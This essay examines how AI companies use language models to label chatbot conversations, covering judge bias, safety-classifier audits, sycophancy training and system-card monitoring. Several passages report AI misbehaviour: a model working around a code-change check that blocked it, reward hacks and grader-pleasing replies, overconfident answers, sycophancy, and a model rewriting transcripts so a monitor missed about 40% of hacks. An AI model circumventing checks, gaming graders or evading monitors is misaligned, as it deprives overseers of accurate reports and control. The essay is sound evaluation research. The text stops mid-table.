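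A 2023 study by Shah and colleagues includes a small test of this kind on real conversations. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, and the study had GPT-4 and two unrelated models label the same Bing Chat conversations by user intent. GPT-4's reported agreement with people was 0.72, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for the others. The related judge therefore did at least as well as the unrelated ones, but favouritism has the least scope when the labels describe the user.

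Facets about the chatbot's behaviour are much closer to grading. To answer questions such as "did the assistant mislead the user?" or "was it sycophantic?", the judge has to look for faults in a reply. In the medical tests by Pombal and colleagues, criteria that describe a fault were more prone to self-preference than those that describe something good. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were also more prone to it, while criteria about following instructions produced comparatively little bias. Studies of emotional support and mental health depend heavily on the kinds of question that are more prone to self-preference.

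*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to safety labelling. It tests how chatbots respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Some prompts come from a supposed child who is too attached to a chatbot, and others from someone trying to exploit a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the replies, including replies from these three models.

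The researchers used 7,489 individual verdicts to estimate how a judge's odds of rating a reply "unacceptable" changed when the judge and the chatbot came from the same family. They controlled for how strict each judge was and how good each chatbot's replies were. The coefficient for a same-family pair was −0.350, which means the odds were about 30% lower ($e^{-0.35} \approx 0.70$).

If an unrelated judge of equal strictness would flag 20% of replies, a related one would flag about 15%. If the unrelated judge would flag 2%, the related one would flag about 1.4%. These differences are real but small compared with the elevenfold overstatement that ordinary false alarms can produce for a rare harm. Same-family leniency matters more when a company compares its chatbot with a competitor's, but Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that even then it didn't substantially change how the chatbots compared.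 Claude Opus 4.6 stayed among the safer chatbots when the researchers removed the Opus judge, which carried 70% of the weight in the official score.

The prompts were artificial and each led to a single reply, so the 30% figure may not hold for long conversations with real users. The figure also combines all four reasons for bias. Opus may have recognised its own phrasing, or it may share Anthropic's view of how to answer a lonely teenager.

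Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name too many problems, but a Claude judge can do this and still be more lenient towards Claude models than towards others. Suppose people find a problem in 3% of Claude's conversations and in 3% of a rival's. A Claude judge that flags 6% of Claude's conversations and 8% of the rival's exaggerates both rates and still favours Claude.

Some of the existing checks couldn't detect whether Claude is lenient towards its own replies. Shao and colleagues tested their questions on WildChat, where Claude judged ChatGPT's replies, and then applied them to Claude's. Claude could agree perfectly with people on WildChat and still be lenient towards itself. In Anthropic's test with artificial chats, Claude both wrote and labelled the chats, so familiar phrasing may have made them easier to sort. To detect leniency, people would have to label more real Claude conversations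 than they did for the studies of emotional support and disempowerment.

### A crossed design

Companies could measure same-family bias by having two judges label two companies' conversations. In this invented example, each judge looks for misleading replies:

| | A's conversations | B's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 4% | 7% |
| Judge B flags | 6% | 5% |

If company A used only its own judge, it would report that B's chatbot misleads people almost twice as often as A's. Company B, using only its own judge, would report that A's chatbot is slightly worse. Judge A's flag rate is three percentage points higher for B's conversations than for A's, while judge B's is one point lower. The difference between these gaps is $3 - (-1)$, or four points.

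This subtraction cancels two things that could look like bias. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the judges' general strictness, $q_A$ and $q_B$ the contributions of the conversations themselves, and $a$ and $b$ each judge's leniency towards its own family. If these simply add up, then

$$\bigl[(s_A + q_B) - (s_A + q_A - a)\bigr] - \bigl[(s_B + q_B - b) - (s_B + q_A)\bigr] = a + b$$

The four points are therefore the two judges' leniency added together. The table can't show how to divide them, and the division decides which chatbot looks worse:

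| Leniency | Judge A would otherwise flag | Judge B would otherwise flag | More misleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points each | 6% of A's, 7% of B's | 6% of A's, 7% of B's | B, by 1 point |
| 4 points, all judge A's | 8% of A's, 7% of B's | 6% of A's, 5% of B's | A, by 1 point |
| 4 points, all judge B's | 4% of A's, 7% of B's | 6% of A's, 9% of B's | B, by 3 points |

A third judge, unrelated to either company, could settle this. If it flagged B's conversations at a rate one percentage point higher than A's, the first row would be right.

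Awuni and colleagues used a design like this with four families of open models and 9,312 judgments. Each judge compared answers from two families at a time. No model judged its own answers, but it did judge those of other models in its family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and other families' answers about 46%, which looks like strong bias. The Yi judge gave about 50% to both its own family and the others, which looks neutral.

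Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges rated the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's 42.1%, so both families received 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others. The difference in answer quality had made Qwen look biased and Yi look neutral. The average advantage across the four families was 6.7 points. Judges also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places, a problem that doesn't arise when a judge labels one conversation at a time.

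A crossed design can also mislead on real logs, because users of different models may ask for different things. Suppose A's users mostly write code, B's users mostly ask for advice, and judge B is strict about code. Judge B will then flag more of A's conversations than of B's, even if it has no bias towards its own family. Awuni and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prompts. Companies that use real conversations would have to compare conversations on the same topic, such as coding with coding.

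A four-point result also doesn't prove that either judge is wrong. Judge A may recognize a phrase that A's chatbot uses to politely decline requests, while judge B misclassifies it as agreement. In that case, judge A's lower count would be more accurate. To find out, people would have to read some of the conversations on which the judges disagree.

The number of conversations needed is manageable. If each judge labels 1,000 conversations from each company and the judges disagree on 6% of them, the four points have a margin of error of about two points. A useful test for a harm that judges flag in about one conversation in a thousand might need roughly 200,000 conversations from each company, but models would do all the labelling.

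Private conversations are harder to obtain, since a company is unlikely to send them to a competitor. It could instead relabel its own logs with an open model run on its own computers. In the example, company A would then see its own judge flag 4% and the open model flag 6%, but it couldn't tell whether its own judge was lenient or the open model was stricter in general. To find out more, it could have both judges label a public dataset of another chatbot's conversations, such as WildChat, and check whether the gap between them changes.

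### Errors that every judge shares

Suppose that 3% of each company's conversations contain a kind of misleading reply that neither judge recognises, perhaps because both models learned the same outdated medical advice. These conversations raise the true rates from 6% and 7% to 9% and 10%. The judges flag none of them, so every number in the original table stays the same. The crossed design still gives four points and does not reveal that both judges miss about a third of the cases.

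The coding and instruction-following tests by Pombal and colleagues suggest that such shared errors are common. The researchers looked at criteria that all 12 models had failed, so every "pass" from a judge was a mistake. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their chance-corrected agreement on these criteria would have been about zero. It was 0.31 for instruction-following and 0.15 for code, so different families tended to wrongly pass the same answers.

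This limits what a company can gain by replacing one judge with a panel. A majority vote of five families reduced the leniency towards GPT-5's programs from a ratio of 20 to about 4. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and little came from mixing families. However, Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

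Cemri and colleagues, who use models to list the ways AI agents fail, test consistency and agreement with human experts separately. Before accepting a taxonomy, they require four model annotators to apply it to new records with an average kappa of at least 0.75. They say this shows only that models can apply the categories consistently, so they also compared the labels with those of human experts. Agreement with the experts was 0.682 for the model-written categories and 0.516 for an existing set written by people. In this case, human experts were needed to show that the model-written categories were better.

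## How the categories feed into safety systems and training

AI companies also use model-generated labels to decide which safety filters to repair and what to teach the next model. A labelling mistake can therefore change how a chatbot responds to people, as well as what a chart shows.

### Checking safety classifiers against Claude's scores

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect and block harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in these classifiers. They took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024 and had Claude rate how "concerning or potentially harmful" each one was, from 1 to 5. A chat about favourite books scores 1, a heated but civil political debate scores 2, talk of possible self-harm scores 4 and an explicit threat of violence scores 5.

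For each cluster of conversations, the researchers compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so roughly half of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other. The clusters where the two disagreed were more useful:

| | Classifiers flag many | Classifiers flag few |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's scores are high | Probably harmful: "ethically unconstrained" roleplay | Possible misses: translations of sexually explicit text |
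| Claude's scores are low | Possible false alarms: job applications, Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics | Probably harmless: legal discussions |

Job applications may have set off the classifiers because they are full of personal details, which also turn up in attempts to track or target someone. Other false alarms included programming questions related to security and requests for help choosing a profile picture. The possible misses included a cluster of "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", of which the classifiers flagged only 31%. Claude may have refused in the other 69%, so the figure doesn't show that it wrote harmful text. Tamkin and colleagues present these findings as leads for improving the classifiers and give no before-and-after comparison.

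The audit treats Claude's score as the ground truth, so it counts every disagreement as the classifiers' mistake. The researchers justify this with the 0.84 rank correlation between Claude's scores and human scores. But the classifiers had already flagged half of the conversations used to calculate that correlation. Any harmful conversations they had missed could only have been in the other half, which was chosen at random and probably contained very few. The correlation therefore provides little evidence that Claude recognises harms the classifiers miss.

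It's also unclear which model produced the scores. Tamkin and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the score as one of the facets that the smaller Claude 3 Haiku extracts.

Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes, because a concerning conversation isn't the same as one that breaks the rules. A conversation in which a user confides thoughts of self-harm would score 4 but probably break no rule. The network of spam accounts that Clio helped uncover did break the rules, though none of the network's conversations would have done so individually.

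A cluster can also look like a case of agreement when the classifiers and Claude have picked out different conversations in it.

### Mistakes that the score and the classifiers share

A harmful conversation with a low score and no flag is counted in the bottom-right cell of the table, which nobody has a reason to check. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they never caught, and their usual method, capture-recapture, shows what we can and can't learn from the comparison.

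Suppose people confirm that 60 of the conversations flagged by the classifiers are harmful, and so are 70 of those with high scores. Of these, 42 are on both lists. Claude therefore found 42 of the classifiers' 60 cases, or 70%. If it finds 70% of all harmful conversations, the total is

$$\frac{60 \times 70}{42} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 88 different conversations, which leaves 12 that both missed.

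This estimate works only if the two methods make independent mistakes. Suppose there are 50 more harmful conversations in a slang that neither the classifiers nor Claude can interpret. Both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and 62 of those conversations are on neither list.

Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible, since the same company built the classifiers and wrote the scoring prompt. If Anthropic retrained the classifiers until their flags matched Claude's scores, the correlation would rise above 0.71, but the classifiers would also learn to miss what Claude misses. People would have to read some conversations from the bottom-right cell to find out what is there.

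### People review clusters before any ban

Anthropic also uses clusters to find accounts that break its rules, but as of 2024 it did not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone. A small number of authorised staff reviewed suspicious clusters first. They found, for example, many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit roleplay, and others reselling access to Claude.

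Before the 2024 US election, Claude selected conversations that related to US politics "even if only loosely", and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Some clusters led to further Clio runs, manual review and the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

The review step protects innocent users. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster don't clearly belong there, so an automatic ban on a cluster of 500 accounts might remove about 15 people for what others did. But reviewers can't act on abuse that never forms a suspicious cluster. The review step also covers only clusters, so a classifier that mistakes a résumé for an attempt to track someone can still cause trouble for the person who wrote it.

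### From a sycophancy rate to training data

In 2026, Anthropic used labels on real conversations to decide what to train its models on. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April, which the researchers filtered for unique users, leaving about 639,000. A classifier then selected 37,657 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as "Should I…?" questions. It left out requests for facts or general opinions.

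The researchers sorted these conversations into nine domains by their most prominent topic, then measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Their classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. An example of sycophancy is telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side.

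Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationship guidance because it had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so a 25% rate comes to about 1,130 conversations, a third of all the sycophantic ones.

That choice depends on the taxonomy. Suppose 6% of conversations about health, the largest domain, were sycophantic, or about 610. If the researchers had split relationships into two equal domains, such as romance and family, each would have had about 565 sycophantic conversations. Health would then have had the most, and Anthropic might have written training data about health instead. Spirituality had the highest rate but influenced the decision less because fewer people asked about it.

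Anthropic then looked for what drove sycophancy in relationship conversations and pointed to pushback from users. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

These figures explain very little of the gap. If six more conversations in every hundred involve pushback, and pushback adds nine percentage points to the sycophancy rate, the overall rate rises by about half a point, but the rate for relationships was 16 points above the average. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but the published rates combine all domains. Part of the link between pushback and sycophancy could also come from how sycophancy is defined, since Claude can fail to hold its position only if somebody challenges it.

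Anthropic built its training data around pushback. The researchers identified common patterns, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and turned them into artificial relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario. A separate instance of Claude then graded how well Claude followed its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

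### What the halved rate measures

Anthropic used the new data in training two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test them, the researchers took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. The test is demanding because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

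Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains. Because these conversations were deliberately difficult, the result doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, since many other things changed between the models.

The selection of conversations may have favoured the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally sycophantic. Each fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations and would fail in the same ones again, but they share only 50 of these failures. If researchers test both models on the 100 conversations where the old model failed, the old model fails in all of them and the new one in 50, so the new model looks half as sycophantic. The size of this effect in Anthropic's test depends on how many of the conversations came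 from Opus 4.6. Both examples in the post involve a different model, Sonnet 4.6, so the effect may be small.

### When a model's relatives set the target and score the result

The study's automated grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5. People checked what Anthropic calls "a small subset" of its verdicts, using conversations that users had shared, but the post gives no rate of agreement. For the 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic had revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time on public data.

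Anthropic doesn't specify in the post which Claude model graded the training replies, or whether the prompt that produced the 25% figure was used again to score the stress test. Even if the prompts differed, Claude models helped choose the training target, graded the training replies and apparently scored the stress test. If these models share a blind spot, that is a problem in addition to any same-family bias.

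Suppose Claude graders treat the sentence "I'm only hearing your side" as a sign of frankness, even when the rest of the reply agrees with everything the user said. Training might then teach the new model to give better advice, or merely to add that sentence:

| In 100 replies | Old model | New model gives better advice | New model adds the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic according to careful readers | 25 | 12 | 25 |
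| Of these, excused by the grader | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Sycophantic according to the grader | 25 | 12 | 12 |

The grader reports the same improvement in both cases. Some evidence suggests that models learn to satisfy graders in this way. In its review of training transcripts, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists instances of "attempting to satisfy the inferred grading criteria, rather than the requested task".

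Several features of the guidance study make it less likely that the improvement was purely cosmetic. The model was trained on artificial scenarios but tested on real conversations. The training grader applied the whole constitution, which covers much more than sycophancy. Sycophancy rates also fell in domains that the new scenarios didn't cover, although a phrase that Claude graders score highly could spread to those domains too.

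Anthropic has a policy for avoiding this kind of circularity. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't directly train models against its audits or its monitoring of deployed models, and treats these as a final test. When researchers find a problem this way, they build a small separate evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

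The guidance study roughly follows this plan, using ordinary traffic, shared conversations and artificial scenarios as its three sources. The natural final test would be to measure ordinary relationship conversations with Opus 4.7 and compare the result with 25%, but the post doesn't report that figure. Even with that comparison, separate data would prevent a model from memorizing the test, but if Claude judges all three sets, a blind spot in its judgment will affect all of them.

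An independent test would need a few changes:

- People judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Users have already shared the test conversations with Anthropic, so privacy is less of an obstacle than usual.
- Researchers choose conversations by topic, whether or not an older model failed in them.
- The user is right in some of the conversations. Otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score.
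- One of the models is a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios, which would show what those scenarios contributed.

This would require reading only 400 replies, 200 for each model. A drop from 25% to 12.5% would then have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a real halving. A judge model from another developer would be cheaper, but it might miss the same things Claude does.

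### Behaviour counts as evidence in a system card

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, usually when it releases the model. The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, includes results from automated monitoring of the model's behavior in use inside Anthropic. The monitored outputs are not from customers' conversations, and some come from tests, but the argument has the same form as one based on usage data.

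| Behaviour | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
| Giving an answer that misrepresents how the model arrived at it | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
| Trying to access a service by illegitimate means | "Very rare" |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests, overtly malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight | No instance found |

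Anthropic doesn't give the number of completions alongside these rates, so a reader can't tell whether "under 0.01%" means a handful of cases or thousands.

The last row also depends on how narrowly Anthropic defines evasion. The detailed section rules out "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion", which the executive summary shortens to "oversight evasion". The same monitoring caught an early version of Opus 5 getting around an automatic check on proposed code changes. The check had wrongly blocked the model, which then ran its own copy of it to find out what had triggered the block and work around it. Most readers would probably call that evading oversight, though not a long-term strategy, so the longer wording fits the evidence better.

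For the same card, Anthropic examined summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. Opus 4.8 wrote the summaries and identified recurring or unusual behaviour, much as Clio does with users' conversations. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The review found a pattern of Opus 5 confidently stating answers that it had treated as guesses in its private reasoning. Anthropic also reports "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals".

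The finding about overconfidence is the stronger of the two, because people can check examples of it. The evidence against hidden goals depends on the summaries including any suspicious behaviour that occurred. Reading 400 transcripts adds only a little, because a behaviour that occurs in one episode in a thousand would appear in a random sample of that size only about a third of the time.

In its later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again cites evidence from internal monitoring in its assessment of the model's alignment.

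### What it means to find nothing

If a monitor reads $N$ outputs and finds no instance of a behaviour, the behaviour could still be happening at a low rate. If the monitor's recall is $r$, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is approximately

$$\frac{3}{N r}$$

For a million outputs, the limit depends heavily on recall:

| Recall | Highest rate consistent with finding nothing |
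|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0% | No limit |

A company can estimate a monitor's recall by testing it on known bad examples. Anthropic did this for a key component of the system that monitors Mythos Preview's training, according to the April risk report. The examples included reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores its work. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough for Anthropic to have rated them a severe issue. It didn't reliably catch one hack in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. This is similar to the worry about sycophancy graders.

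Recall was lower when a model tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After one rewriting attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to raise a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

Anthropic doesn't train its models against this monitor, so it considers the 50-edit test unrealistically harsh. A company that did train against it might also lower the monitor's recall by accident. The number of detected problems would then fall partly because the model behaved better and partly because the monitor missed more problems, and the count alone wouldn't show how much each contributed.

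If clustering misses a pattern, later tests can miss it too. According to an online guide to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used Clio's clusters of real usage to generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's preferences. A type of request that never formed a cluster would have been unlikely to inspire any of those tasks.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors". Harmful use can escape detection because of errors in the pipeline or because someone has deliberately disguised it. Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

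## What outsiders can check

AI companies themselves ran most of the checks described so far, on conversations that almost nobody else is allowed to read. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on Claude conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time external researchers had done public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

### How the pilot worked

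The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The two universities studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied conversations from Claude Code. The samples included free and paid personal accounts but no business customers.

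A study went through five steps:

1. The researchers wrote their questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could run.
2. They tested the questions on WildChat and had a last chance to revise them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version, and Claude then answered the questions for every conversation in the sample.
4. Anthropic's staff read every cluster name and description, and redacted or removed some.
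5. The researchers received the remaining clusters and tallies, but no conversations. They had about 60 days to analyse them and share a draft.

Anthropic limited its review rights by contract to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. "Research accuracy" is the vaguest of the four, and the only corrections Anthropic requested were to how the drafts described its methods. Publishing those requests would show readers how Anthropic used its right to review for accuracy.

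Anthropic does report how much it redacted or removed from the open-ended clusters:

| Study | Clusters | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, not counting one facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. But Shao and colleagues, who ran the Stanford study, say Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that all their statistics cover only the remaining conversations. If so, the study's counts omit conversations that they would have included if Anthropic had redacted only descriptions.

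This hardly matters for the main findings, but it could matter a lot for rare ones. Shao and colleagues attribute 0.6% of friction, or about 750 conversations, to users with adversarial intent. If Anthropic removed nearly 5% of the original sample, it removed about 13,000 conversations, and many of them probably came from such users.

Anthropic has published the exact outputs that its partners received. Before the release, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the data. The team identified no users, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic describes no comparable outside test of whether the labels were right.

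### What a reader can verify about "over half"

According to Anthropic's summary of the Stanford study, over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. Readers can check much of this claim against the published details. The share falls to about 37% when conversations without a task are included.

The word "delegating" is also doubtful. The prompt has Claude rate the task "discussed in this conversation" by how reversible it is, who sees the result and how much damage a mistake would do. It doesn't cover how much of the task the user handed over, so someone who writes a contract herself and asks Claude to check one clause could count as delegating a high-stakes task.

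Shao and colleagues also publish examples from WildChat. One request, for a school presentation about the Rohingya crisis, is labeled "consequential" because other people will see the presentation, the subject is sensitive and it affects a grade. That fits the definition, but few readers would expect "consequential work" to include homework. Coursework had the lowest average stakes of the nine domains in the study, so it probably doesn't account for most of the result. The released data include cross-tabulations between facets, which should let anyone recalculate the share without coursework.

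The prompts also help outsiders check other findings. Shao and colleagues report that humans lead in 72% of conversations, and Anthropic describes these as cases where people set the direction. But the prompt defines that option as "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". A user who asks for an essay, answers one question about its length and takes the result could fit this definition without directing much of the work.

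Readers can't check whether Claude applied the categories correctly to Claude conversations, and neither can the researchers, who acknowledge this. The result is fairly sensitive to labelling mistakes. Of the conversations with a task, Claude labelled 44% consequential and another 12% high-stakes. If one in seven of the "consequential" ones belonged a level lower, and no mistakes went the other way, the combined share would fall from 56% to just below half.

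The ranking of domains is probably more reliable. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations rated high-stakes. The prompt's examples of high-stakes tasks probably don't explain this result. Two of them, contracts and regulatory filings, are legal or financial, but the other two are software deployments and security patches, and software development still ranked in the middle.

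### Independent questions, dependent measurements

Researchers in the pilot had considerable freedom to choose their own questions. This is valuable because a company that chooses every question can avoid the awkward ones. OpenAI's public usage statistics, by comparison, cover only the questions OpenAI chose.

The researchers were much less independent in measurement. Anthropic drew the sample, ran the tool and decided what to remove, and Claude did all the reading.

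In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. But Claude judged both sides of each conversation from the same transcript. If it tends to rate Claude as warm and the user as happy whenever an exchange sounds friendly, the two ratings will correlate whatever the users felt. The group's independence doesn't protect against this, but asking some users how they felt would.

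Company studies also depend on models to classify conversations. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three that sorted conversations by occupational task. Anthropic used Claude to sort Claude conversations, OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to sort ChatGPT's, and Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort Copilot's.

### Public conversations

When a dataset is public, anyone can read the conversations, change the categories and label everything again. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) maps conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, to occupational tasks using gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Outsiders could therefore repeat the whole study, or label the conversations with a different model and see what changes.

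The trouble is that public conversations differ from company traffic in several ways:

- **Users.** WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and agreed to have their conversations published.
- **Length.** Exchanges of just two turns make up over 60% of WildChat, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026). In the Stanford study, even conversations about the lowest-stakes tasks averaged 6.5 turns.
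- **Harmful content.** The largest WildChat collection had about 4.8 million conversations, but the public version has about 3.2 million, because its creators filtered out toxic ones. This makes it a poor place to count harms.
- **Chatbot.** Most public conversations are with ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that people had shared through public links. In one of its comparisons of five chatbots, only 946 of about 142,000 conversations are with Claude.

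The AI Observatory combines seven datasets to reduce dependence on any one source. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who leads the Observatory with Shayne Longpre, says of what AI companies report that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

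The Observatory is still small for some purposes. If severe reality distortion occurred there at the rate Anthropic estimated for Claude, 1 in 1,300 conversations, the whole collection would have about 19 cases.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) applies a taxonomy to three public datasets. The taxonomy has nine functions (what the user wants done), nine broad topics, and four ways a later message can relate to the earlier task. A conversation can have several labels of each type. Two of the datasets are LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out and compare models, and ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online.

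| Category | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content generation | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Advice, guidance and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Health and relationships | 37.3% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| Adult and illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

The share of conversations that involve advice can double depending on the dataset. The figures for health and relationships barely differ between datasets, but they are far higher than Anthropic's 2.9% for affective conversations. Much of that gap must come from definitions, since the Observatory's category includes health and a conversation can get the label even if the topic is secondary. Still, over a third seems high. Perhaps the judge also counted fiction about couples. Because WildChat is public, anyone who doubts the figure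 can check it by reading a hundred of those conversations.

### What the categories leave out

Suh and Chang's main experiment suggests that WildChat wouldn't resemble Claude traffic even if one selected conversations so that the shares of each topic and task matched.

The researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, hid the chatbot's replies and deleted obvious clues such as privacy tags. They then trained a simple classifier, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, to guess which dataset a conversation came from. It was right 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% for random guessing. In a test with three of the datasets, it was right 72.5% of the time. A version that saw only the number of turns and words was right 38.8% of the time, so the full classifier was mostly using what people wrote.

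Next, they took pairs of datasets and selected equally large subsets with the same totals for every category in the Observatory's taxonomy. They also matched the average number and length of the users' messages. A new classifier, trained on these subsets, had almost as little trouble as before:

| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS | 78.7% | 74.9% |
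| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so between 82% and 92% of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained. Matching in the other direction worked much better. When Suh and Chang selected conversations that the classifier scored as equally typical of LMSYS and ShareGPT, the difference in users' functions between the two datasets fell from 13.05 percentage points to 1.57. Two random halves of the same dataset typically differ by 1.27 points.

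The classifier had therefore picked up most of what the categories describe and a lot that they leave out. Two datasets could have the same published share of health conversations, say 10%, even if most of the people asking were nurses in one and worried parents in the other.

The experiment has limits. Suh and Chang matched the total for each category but not the combinations, so one dataset might have advice about health and writing about technology while the other had advice about technology and writing about health. The classifier may also rely on quirks of phrasing that are irrelevant to the study of AI use.

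Some of the differences seem to matter, though. Suh and Chang trained models to imitate the users in each dataset, then had each imitation user bring the same 100 maths problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 9.6% of them with the user trained on WildChat and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat. If users' habits affect results that much, a question about friction could easily give different results on WildChat and on Claude, even after matching the topics.

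### Surveys and donated histories

Outsiders can also compare company figures with surveys. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites data from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which US workers report how they use AI. The most common 5% of tasks account for 19% of use in the survey, but 57% in data based on chats. *Who Uses AI?* attributes this distortion to the step that maps conversations to tasks. That could happen if, for example, a judge model assigns ambiguous conversations to the same few of the thousands of possible tasks. Workers may also misremember how they use AI, but a threefold difference is a good reason to check the mapping.

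Another option is to ask users for their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the US, containing more than 1.1 million prompts. If Claude users shared their histories, researchers could read the conversations and run the Stanford questions on them. People who sell their chat histories aren't typical users, and some would presumably hold back the embarrassing parts. But this is probably the closest outsiders could get to testing Claude's labels on real Claude conversations without the company's help.

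### What a study would need to publish

To check a study properly, readers need its exact prompts, its definitions with examples of difficult cases, the version of the judge model, a description of the sample, and a confusion matrix.

The description of the sample should list everything the researchers filtered out. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025) reported that 37.2% of queries sent to Claude were in computer and mathematical fields. But Anthropic's Deep Ganguli said in the same article that the company had kept only conversations about work. The share of all queries was therefore presumably lower than 37.2%.

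A confusion matrix shows, for each label that people chose, how often the judge model chose each of the possible labels. It's more useful than an agreement rate because it shows the direction of the mistakes. Suppose people read 200 conversations and find that 100 are consequential:

| | Other conversations labelled consequential | Consequential conversations missed | Agreement with people | Published share |
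|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 70% |

Both judges agree with people equally often, but the second one overstates the share by 20 percentage points.

Here is how three studies do on this list:

| | Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations | Shao and colleagues | Suh and Chang |
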